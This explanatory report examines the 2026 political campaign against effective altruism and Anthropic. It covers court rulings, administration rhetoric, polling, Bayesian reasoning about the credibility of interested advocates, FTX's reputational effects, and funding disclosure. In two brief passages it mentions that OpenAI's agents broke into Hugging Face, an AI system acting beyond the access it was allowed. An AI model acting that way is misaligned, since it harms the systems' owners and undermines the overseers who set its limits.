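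Neither court had to decide whether effective altruism influenced Anthropic's policy. The appeals ruling supports the view that a supplier's restrictions can cause practical problems for an army, but it does not support Hegseth's account of Anthropic's motive, since the majority did not dispute that the company had acted without hostile intent.

In October, seventeen former national security officials who had served under presidents of both parties asked the full appeals court to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* summarises their filing. They pointed out that Hegseth announced the designation four days before he issued the formal finding that was supposed to justify it. They also warned that companies could not keep promises to develop AI safely if the Pentagon could impose the same penalty for any safeguard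 it disliked. Several of the best-known signatories, including Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, had been senior advisers to Democratic presidents, but the dates they cited are public.

### September 2026

The administration began attacking the wider movement after a week of alarming news. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill all humans. On 12 September, Amodei published his essay on slowing frontier AI development, and other AI executives soon voiced similar concerns.

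Some critics of AI companies regard warnings of doom as a way to advertise a powerful product. Coxon's case is a poor example because, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195*, he had pledged by November to donate his equity. If he does, he will gain nothing personally from a rise in Anthropic's share price. The pledge does not answer Goertzel's charge that the movement helped to publicise him, or show whether he is right about AI.

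On 14 September, Trump replied to the calls for a slowdown. "The whole thing is a hoax," he told Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and on social media he compared fears of AI to the investigation of his campaign's links to Russia. Over about the next two days, according to Scribner (2026) in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, the Pentagon technology office's account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, and Sacks renewed his attack on the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, treated the posts as part of a deliberate effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

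The movement was a convenient target because most of its members lean left, few voters had heard of it, and some of its concerns sound odd out of context. Nolan and Forlini report that the administration feared losing ground to China and feared that a slowdown could bring down a stock market that AI companies had lifted. They think officials used culture-war language to discredit public anxiety before Congress could pass laws in response to it.

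By 24 September the memo about "The Anthropic knot" was circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo report that its author, a Trump political adviser, doesn't work there and wrote it with the president in mind. The memo claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". It also brought up abortion, veganism and Bankman-Fried's crimes, without connecting them to Amodei.

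Some of this exaggerates real beliefs. Many effective altruists do think a stranger abroad matters as much as a neighbour, and some take the suffering of shrimp seriously. But "over" doesn't describe how they use money. Respondents to the 2024 survey would have given a smaller share of the movement's resources to animals than to people alive today. GiveWell's largest programmes, which protect young children from malaria, are hard to describe as a choice against families.

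The press also attacked effective altruism, with the New York Post calling it a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller calling it "The AI Doomsday Cartel", according to an AFP article in Khaleej Times. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret sincerely, and that the movement could explain them better. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought the movement's lack of a leader was good, though it sometimes means nobody tells the movement's side of the story.

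### The campaign after the midterms

The administration's attacks on Anthropic continued after Republicans lost Congress in November. On the 10th a think tank allied with Trump urged the appeals court to let its ruling stand. Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reports that the think tank cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats from frontier models. Trump had called such threats a hoax two months earlier. His allies can't consistently make both arguments, because a court can hardly rely on Anthropic's warnings if they are false.

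Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government asked the full court on 18 November not to rehear the case, arguing that the case raised no legal question of wide importance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected a rehearing anyway, because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

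Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The next morning Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that an appeals court had confirmed it. He described the September ruling correctly but did not mention the August one. The shares had closed at $97.17 on the first day and were trading at around $87 as he spoke. They had been falling before the interview, so he can't have caused the whole drop. Even Steve Bannon, a Trump ally and a critic of AI companies, complained about the timing.

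### Opponents of regulation who objected

Several people and groups that usually want less regulation criticised the treatment of Anthropic. National Review, a conservative magazine, called Hegseth's designation "a boneheaded move" that would deter investment in new technology. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that has lobbied against state AI bills, objected to the appeals ruling. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the precedent "troubling" because it widens what counts as a supply chain risk and creates uncertainty for contractors.

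They were defending a company's right to negotiate, which people can do even if they think effective altruism is foolish. Someone who fears heavy-handed regulators has good reason to fear an official who can punish a supplier for its contract terms. Dislike of effective altruists is also not confined to Trump's supporters. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous".

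### Competition with China

Besides irrelevant insults about shrimp and cults, opponents of regulation have raised objections that bear on whether a safety rule is a good idea. Officials most often argue that rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up. If advanced AI brings military power, a country that falls behind may be unable to recover. California's laws also would not govern how a Chinese company trains its models in China.

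How much regulation would shrink America's lead over China depends on the rule. If American companies are six months ahead, a compulsory three-month review before each release could use up half of that lead, at least for the public versions of their models. Publishing a safety framework or reporting an accident would use up almost none of it. Concern about losing the lead is therefore a strong objection to a pause that China doesn't join, but a weak one to most of what legislators have passed.

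Some safety rules would help the United States stay ahead of China. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, says it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing American models' weights, and suggests making companies fix their security before they train more powerful systems. Anthropic favours tight controls on chip exports. In its 2025 response to Trump's AI plan, it called those controls and transparency standards "crucial next steps for securing American AI leadership". That December, its head of national security testified at a Senate hearing on competition with China (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Export controls also hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company has a commercial interest in recommending them. But the same month, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced chips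 to approved Chinese buyers, so it is odd to single out the safety movement as careless about China.

### Lost benefits

Delaying AI could also lead to deaths. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), Andreessen wrote that slowing AI would prevent it from saving people, and he called those deaths a form of murder. The word is extreme, but effective altruists can't dismiss the reasoning, because they also count the lives a decision fails to save.

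A calculation with partly invented figures illustrates the tradeoff in delaying advanced AI. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent 1 percent of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to 600,000 more deaths. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the delay would save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the probability of human extinction by 600,000 ÷ 8 billion, or about one in 13,000. On these figures, someone should support the delay only if they think a year of extra safety research would lower the risk by more than that.

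Nobody can measure which of them is right, and the calculation leaves out poverty, pain and everything else that AI might relieve or worsen. It still shows that people who want a long pause should estimate how much it would harm the sick. The laws in California and New York don't require anyone to pause, so Andreessen's argument barely applies to them.

### Unelected influence

A few rich, unelected people have had unusual influence on AI policy. That complaint is fair, and it applies equally to Andreessen, whose money helped found the other side's super PACs, and to Sacks, who moved between a venture capital firm and the White House. But as with the left's version of the complaint, donors still need elected legislators to pass their bills.

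Public opinion makes it harder to argue that donors have imposed safety rules on an unwilling country. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. But he campaigns for such rules himself, and people may support safety in general while disliking a particular bill. Barring lawmakers from listening to effective altruists would leave them with the companies' lobbyists. Publishing the names of donors to advocacy groups on both sides would instead let voters judge the donors' influence.

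### The evidence for extinction

The evidence that AI will cause human extinction is weak, in the sense that nobody has observed anything close to it and no experiment can test it. Supporters often cite experts' estimates instead. Adelstein told Roytburg that even AI developers see a chance of a few percent. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median answer among AI researchers was a 5 percent chance of extinction or a comparable disaster. AI Impacts has taken money from EA donors, and only about 15 percent of the researchers it contacted replied. Expertise in building AI also doesn't make someone good at forecasting human extinction.

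Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax needs evidence too, and he has offered none. A person who doubts the 5 percent estimate might reasonably put the risk at one in a thousand, which would still be high for a disaster that could kill everyone. Anyone who wants to justify ignoring the risk would need reasons to think it is far lower than that.

Trump's own government has acted as if powerful AI carries risks. It restricted two of Anthropic's models in June and set up a system for reviewing others before release. In May, Michael told CNBC that Mythos, which is skilled at finding flaws in software, was "a separate national security moment". Officials and legislators can fear cyberattacks without believing that AI threatens human extinction. The duties to test models, report incidents and protect weights would help against hackers even if Trump is right to dismiss the risk of extinction.

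## How association with effective altruism affects the credibility of proposals

A legislator who learns that effective altruism (EA) donors pay an expert's salary has a reason to give the expert's opinion less weight. The more readily the expert would endorse a bad rule, the less weight the opinion deserves. Voters and politicians don't necessarily reason this way, and the evidence about how they react is patchy.

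### What an interested source's endorsement is worth

The figures in this example are invented. A legislator thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a proposed safety rule is warranted, meaning that it would do more good than harm. An expert who endorses 80 percent of warranted rules and 20 percent of unwarranted ones then endorses this one. Bayes' rule, the method behind the earlier example about the Hugging Face breach, gives the legislator's new estimate:

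(0.4 × 0.8) ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 73 percent

Now suppose the endorsement comes from an advocate who likes almost every rule of this kind. She endorses 95 percent of the warranted ones and 85 percent of the unwarranted ones:

(0.4 × 0.95) ÷ (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.85) = 0.38 ÷ 0.89 ≈ 43 percent

Her support barely changes the estimate because she would probably have given it anyway.

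If the legislator had believed the advocate was a careful expert and a reporter then revealed otherwise, the legislator's estimate should fall from 73 percent to 43 percent. It should not fall below 40 percent, its level before any endorsement, because the reporter removed a reason to support the rule but gave no reason to oppose it.

An endorsement counts against a rule only if the endorser is more likely to support bad rules than good ones. Suppose a company that wants to shut out competitors endorses 60 percent of unwarranted rules and 40 percent of warranted ones. Its support should lower the estimated probability that a rule is warranted from 40 percent to about 31 percent. A charge of regulatory capture, if true, would therefore be an argument against a rule. Its supporters' association with effective altruism would be one only if someone could show that effective altruists favour harmful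 rules over useful ones.

An advocate's objection is more informative than her endorsement. If the advocate in the example declined to endorse the rule, the legislator's estimate should drop from 40 percent to 18. American courts rely on a similar idea when they admit some second-hand statements that would have harmed the speaker's interests. METR's finding that AI tools slowed experienced programmers deserves extra weight for the same reason.

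Nobody knows these rates for a real adviser, but a legislator can look at the adviser's record. An adviser who has worked on AI policy for five years and never opposed a safety bill is probably closer to the advocate. Some Horizon fellows have published arguments against heavy regulation, so not everyone with EA funding endorses every safety proposal.

### Several groups with one funder

Three endorsements are much stronger evidence than one if the experts reached their views separately. If all three are repeating a single judgement, perhaps from a report that their shared funder paid for, the second and third add nothing. The table starts from the same 40 percent and includes a case with an even chance that the three are repeating one judgement.

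| Who endorses the rule | Chance of this if the rule is warranted | Chance if it is not | Legislator's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One careful expert | 80% | 20% | 73% |
| One advocate | 95% | 85% | 43% |
| Three experts who judge separately | 51% | 0.8% | 98% |
| Three experts, with an even chance of one shared judgement | 66% | 10% | 81% |
| Three experts who share one judgement | 80% | 20% | 73% |

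A funder can reduce independence without telling anyone what to write, by choosing grantees who already agree with it. People who would have disagreed then never get the money to publish. Jacobin's complaint that EA money increasingly goes to other effective altruists therefore matters even if every grantee is honest.

Shared funding also reduces the weight that the other side's positions deserve. Four people supplied almost all the money that Leading the Future's super PACs reported raising, so its Democratic and Republican arms don't represent two independent opinions about regulation. When the actors' union supported SB 1047, by contrast, it added an independent opinion, which another grantee of Open Philanthropy could not have done.

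### Evidence that readers can check

People can check some claims about AI without trusting effective altruists. Meta published the number of parameters and training tokens for its largest model of 2024, so anyone can calculate by multiplication that training it took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Britain's AI Security Institute gives away its testing software, so a sceptical laboratory can run the same test and compare the results.

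Readers can't see much of the evidence for METR's finding about Anthropic's faster progress, so the finding is harder to check and METR's social ties to AI companies matter more. A group with an awkward reputation can therefore make its claims more credible by publishing its data and methods.

Checkable facts can still mislead if an advocate selects them. A report on ten accidents may be accurate but leave out ten thousand tests in which nothing went wrong. Asking an informed opponent what is missing will usually reveal the omission faster than investigating the advocate's associations.

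### The collapse of FTX

The worst damage to effective altruism's reputation came from a fraud unrelated to AI. Sam Bankman-Fried said he was making money to give it away, and his foundation had become a large donor to AI safety. In November 2022, customers of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, rushed to withdraw their deposits. FTX could not pay them because it had let Alameda Research, a trading firm he also owned, use billions of dollars of customers' money. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

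Time magazine reported in March 2023 that former colleagues of Sam Bankman-Fried had warned several of effective altruism's leaders about him years before FTX collapsed. This is fair evidence that those leaders could misjudge a rich ally. It is a reason to discount assurances that depend on their judgement of people, such as an assurance that a particular AI company deserves trust, but it has no bearing on whether 72 hours is a sensible deadline for reporting an accident.

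*How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* summarises a December 2022 survey of EA members. Their average satisfaction with the movement fell after the collapse by between half a point and one point on a ten-point scale, to about 7.5. More than 30 percent of respondents said they had substantially lost trust in EA's public figures or leaders. Of the 951 people who gave satisfaction scores for both before and after the collapse, 43 percent gave a lower score for afterwards and 4 percent gave a higher one.

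People signed Giving What We Can's pledge at a rate about 70 percent lower in 2023 than in 2022. The movement's newsletter, which had been gaining about 290 subscribers a month, began losing about 150 a month. Disillusionment may explain these declines, but the collapse also removed a donor who had paid for outreach.

Most outsiders didn't connect FTX with EA. Rethink Priorities interviewed students on American campuses between November 2022 and February 2023, and only 13 of the 233 who had come across EA mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. It also surveyed the general public before and after FTX collapsed. *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* describes one of the earlier surveys, of 6,130 people in April 2022. After the collapse, people who knew of EA still viewed it positively, and their attitudes may have improved, though those who also knew about FTX thought less of the movement.

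Effective altruism's association with FTX lasted. In *Pulse 2024*, a later survey of the public, nine respondents alluded to FTX when explaining what effective altruism was. All nine viewed the movement negatively, and they made up more than half of the respondents who did. Nine people are too few for a precise estimate, and people who follow financial scandals may be more critical of rich donors anyway. But writers still mention the connection. The New Republic began its October 2026 article with FTX, and a month later Jacobin illustrated its own article with a photograph of Alameda's former chief executive leaving court.

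### How few people know the movement

Association with effective altruism can't discredit a proposal among people who have never heard of effective altruism. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 and estimated that 12 percent would claim to have heard of it. But 8 percent also claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had invented. When respondents had to explain what effective altruism meant, the estimate of real awareness fell to between 1 and 2 percent, or to less than 1 percent under a stricter standard.

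Among people who knew the movement, 65 to 70 percent viewed it positively and 20 to 28 percent negatively. These figures fit Singer's October 2026 claim that most people familiar with EA's ideas support it. But that group is very small, and the survey came more than a year before the administration's campaign. Rethink Priorities also belongs to the movement's wider network, although its use of an invented term to catch false claims suggests it was not trying to flatter anyone.

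The campaign has probably made the name "effective altruism" better known. By 15 September 2026, Scribner was explaining this "obscure philosophy" to Axios' readers. Many Americans may have first heard of effective altruism through an attack by the Pentagon, with no earlier impression to weigh against it.

### Polls on AI before and after the campaign

Americans already wanted more regulation of AI when the campaign began. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. The institute campaigns for such limits, but a university centre, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), found similar support. In its survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, 65 percent of respondents, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, said the government had done too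 little to regulate AI.

In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent called that outcome almost certain, 20 percent thought the risk significant and 26 percent thought it moderate. The 63 percent figure is easy to misread because one person might call a 5 percent risk "moderate" and another might use the word for a 50 percent risk. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a much lower number from a differently worded October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, in which 33 percent saw a "high risk" of extinction from AI.

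The Politico poll can't show that anti-AI feeling has grown since the campaign started, because the pollsters interviewed people on 13–15 September, just as the attacks were beginning. Nolan and Forlini nevertheless cite it as a sign of such growth. The pollsters worked for Public First, a London firm that shares only its name with the American super PAC network.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) allows a better comparison. On 30 September, 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March, when Quinnipiac's release had already described views of AI as souring. The September poll also found that 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if development slowed, and 9 percent opposed it. A week later, 64 percent told another pollster, AP-NORC, that AI was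 developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

| When | Pollster | View | Share who held it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Development should be slow and heavily regulated | Nearly three-quarters |
| February–March 2026 | Annenberg | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% |
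| 13–15 September 2026 | Politico | AI is good enough, so pause development to reduce risks | 48% |
| 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac | Companies should have to meet independent safety standards | 86% |
| October 2026 | AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | 64% |

These questions differ too much for the answers to show a trend. The jump from 48 to 86 percent, for example, comes from asking about safety standards instead of a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

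Support for safety rules was still high after the campaign's first weeks, so the attacks did not quickly turn the public against the rules. The administration could still have had some effect, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between Quinnipiac's two polls, and alarm about that might have offset it. In the ABC poll, 40 percent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, against 24 percent of Republicans. That gap is consistent with some influence from Trump, though it could also predate the campaign.

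Legislators also risk little by ignoring high public support if voters care more about other issues. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters from just before the summer. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of all respondents named AI as one of their top two issues.

People also judge a warning separately from the person who gives it. About half of respondents in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26 percent called the warnings marketing. Yet in a Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many Americans apparently think these executives are sincere about the danger but don't trust them to manage it, which is a fairly good reason to want outside checks.

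### Testing the messenger

None of the questions in these polls mentions effective altruism, so the answers can't show whether people would like a rule less if they knew who had promoted it. Researchers could test this by describing the same plan for outside audits to randomly assigned groups. They would tell one group that the plan came from an EA-funded institute, another that it came from a panel of retired generals, and a third that it came from a trade union, and give a fourth group no source. Any difference in support between the groups would be the effect of the stated source.

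Rethink Priorities' *Testing framings of EA and longtermism* tested different descriptions of the movement's ideas. "Longtermism" did surprisingly badly compared with "global catastrophic risks". This result is useful for choosing wording, but the study did not test whether a proposal is less credible when the person making it is associated with effective altruism.

Research on other policies suggests that who supports a proposal can matter a great deal. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave American students descriptions of welfare programmes and told some of them which party supported each one. The students tended to follow their party even when the programme was unusually generous or harsh by that party's standards, and they believed they had judged it on its merits. A Republican voter who came to see outside audits as an effective altruist idea might turn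 against them in the same way. But in 2025 the great majority of voters could not explain what effective altruism was, so officials would first have to teach them the association.

### Legislators and their staff

Congressional staff probably know the movement much better than voters do. Rethink Priorities found that awareness of EA was higher among richer and more educated people between 25 and 45, and higher still among those who had attended certain elite universities. Many aides fit that description. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* mentions claims, untested at the time, that people who work in policy were unusually shaken by the collapse. One of its authors suspected that effective altruists in policy jobs overestimate how much others care about the movement's troubles.

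A senator can also believe an adviser and still avoid being seen with her, because an opponent could use the association in an advertisement even if her advice is sound. The administration's campaign could make such associations more politically damaging for Republicans without changing anybody's mind about AI.

The few public cases are mixed. In late 2023, House Science Committee leaders questioned the process through which RAND seemed likely to receive federal money. But three months earlier, Mitt Romney had taken a RAND scientist's testimony seriously.

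Wiblin names three Republican senators, Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn, as leaders of the push to act on AI. He thinks the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress. Wiblin would like this to be true, but his view is consistent with the interest that members of Congress showed in meeting Nate Soares that autumn. Even if Coxon's ties to effective altruism put legislators off, those members still asked what to do.

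### Similar ideas from a hostile government

The Trump administration adopted mild versions of some ideas favoured by effective altruists in the same year that its officials mocked the movement. In early 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future "by hand-wringing about safety". In February 2026 Pete Hegseth derided "defective altruism" and tried to cut Anthropic off from military work.

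About two months later, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting new models. By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Anthropic's Mythos at finding security flaws. Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their early plans. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block their release.

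The executive order of 2 June 2026 took roughly that form, with reviews that developers can decline. According to Klare, it also calls for a clearinghouse where government and industry would find and fix software flaws together. Four days later, a presidential memorandum required rigorous testing of AI systems used for national security. It also lets the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against administration policy. In the same week that it took up pre-release testing, the administration thus gained a power it could use in another dispute like the one with Anthropic, the company most often linked to EA.

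The White House accord followed on 29 September, fifteen days after Trump called the danger from AI a hoax. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies had agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Pulse of NH reported that Trump called the accord a "constitution" for the companies. He described it as morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

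| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens? | Developers report their test results to the government | The government reviews models before release | Companies set up internal controls and hire an auditor |
| May a company decline? | No, if its model is above the compute threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Can the government block a release? | No | No | No |

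Trump's order and accord both resemble proposals from EA-funded researchers, and the accord came less than three weeks after Dario Amodei had asked for outside evaluators. The resemblance doesn't prove that the movement influenced either document, because fear of hackers better explains the order and companies had their own reasons to prefer a voluntary accord to a law. But it does show that an administration can attack effective altruists and still adopt measures like theirs when events make those measures useful.

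It is harder to know whether the attacks weakened the result. Officials kept the testing and auditing but didn't make them compulsory. They had opposed binding rules from the start, so the attacks may not explain that choice. Looking only at ideas that succeeded could also miss the effect of the attacks on those that failed. Congress never adopted licensing, for example, perhaps partly because of the movement's reputation and partly because of the cost to companies. Internal drafts would help settle this, especially if one contained a compulsory review that someone removed because they considered it an effective altruist idea.

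### Disclaiming the label

Several people with old ties to effective altruism (EA) now say they don't belong to the movement. This is accurate for those who disagree with it, and it lets a company comment on a bill without having to discuss shrimp welfare or FTX. Disavowing the movement works less well when the ties are on record. The AFP article in Khaleej Times mentions Dario Amodei's distance from EA and, in the next paragraph, his family tie to Holden Karnofsky. If an executive disclosed such ties himself and then said where he disagreed with the movement, reporters would have less to reveal.

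The movement as a whole also suffers when successful people drop the effective altruism label. If they keep doing so, the public will know the movement mainly through those who disgraced it. In early 2025, 20 percent of Americans said they had heard of Bankman-Fried. About as few said they had heard of William MacAskill, who helped found the movement, as said they had heard of a person the researchers had made up.

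### Open Philanthropy's new name

When Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, it said the change was part of a plan to work with many more donors besides Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

If more donors join, the foundation's grantees will become less dependent on one couple, which would add more credibility than a new name can. The old name, Open Philanthropy, carried little stigma with the public, since only 4 percent of Americans said in early 2025 that they had heard of it. Reporters and congressional staff knew it better, and some of them will suspect the foundation of hiding its past, whatever its reasons for the change. Someone reading a 2023 article about Open Philanthropy's fellows may also not realise that the same foundation is funding a group in the news today. The foundation could easily prevent most of that confusion by printing both names on its grant records.

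### Broader coalitions

A union or a child-safety group that has studied a bill for its own reasons adds a separate judgement, like the independent experts in the earlier example. Safety groups can find such partners more easily if they campaign on dangers that many people already fear. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52 percent of Americans were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents acting on their own, while 33 percent were more worried about the agents. In the ABC poll, 73 percent, including majorities in both parties, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems.

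But partners have their own demands. A group whose main worry is extinction may have to spend months on chatbots for children or electricity bills near data centres. If it pays its partners, they also stop being independent, and opponents will call them a front. David Sacks accused Humans First, an AI safety group, of being one, claiming that effective altruists were using it to turn conservatives against the AI industry. One of its members, who is both a conservative and an effective altruist, objected angrily. A group could answer this accusation more easily if it could show that most of its money came from outside effective altruism.

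### Disclosing who pays

Disclosing funding sources helps readers tell how many independent opinions support a proposal. If three institutes each disclosed that the same foundation supplied 60 percent of their income, a legislator would know not to treat their joint letter as three independent opinions. Disclosing this voluntarily also looks better than having a reporter discover it.

People are not very good at adjusting for disclosed conflicts of interest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) paid participants to guess the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't correct for it enough, so disclosure left the guessers worse off. An institute that only reveals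 its donors could have a similar effect, so it should also publish the evidence behind its advice.

Donors also have reasons to want privacy. A government that has tried to punish Anthropic over a contract could punish a donor, and some people may stop giving if they expect to be named in a hostile memo. But critics have already traced much of the movement's money through tax filings and grant databases, so a group that keeps its donors secret may gain less protection than it hopes and still look as if it has something to hide.

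### Explaining the movement in public

After FTX collapsed, some members complained that the movement's leaders had gone quiet and blamed legal advice. The Centre for Effective Altruism is now trying to be more open. Its head, Zachary Robinson, told AFP that he saw the current scrutiny as a chance to do so because "people are curious to learn about us now". The Centre was already growing again by then, although *CEA is growing again* reports that its spending rose by only 0.4 percent in 2025.

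Explaining EA to people may help. In early 2025 Rethink Priorities gave a short description of EA to people who hadn't heard of it, and 57 percent reacted positively, 36 percent neutrally and 7 percent negatively. But the description was a friendly one that put evidence and cost-effective charity first and mentioned AI only at the end, and a Pentagon official would describe EA differently.

Republicans were also less positive than Democrats, at 50 percent compared with 67, and their support had fallen since the previous summer. Talking more about effective altruism may therefore gain the movement supporters while making AI safety look like one party's cause. Effective altruists who mainly want Congress to pass a particular bill could reasonably leave the movement out of their speeches, provided they answer honestly when asked who pays them.

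The Economist wrote in a leader, republished by the Hindustan Times, that critics find it easier "to play the nerd than the ball", meaning to attack the person rather than the argument. The movement's openness gives them more people to attack, such as members who have argued publicly for open borders. Robinson can say that most effective altruists have other priorities, but opponents can still quote those who prioritize open borders.
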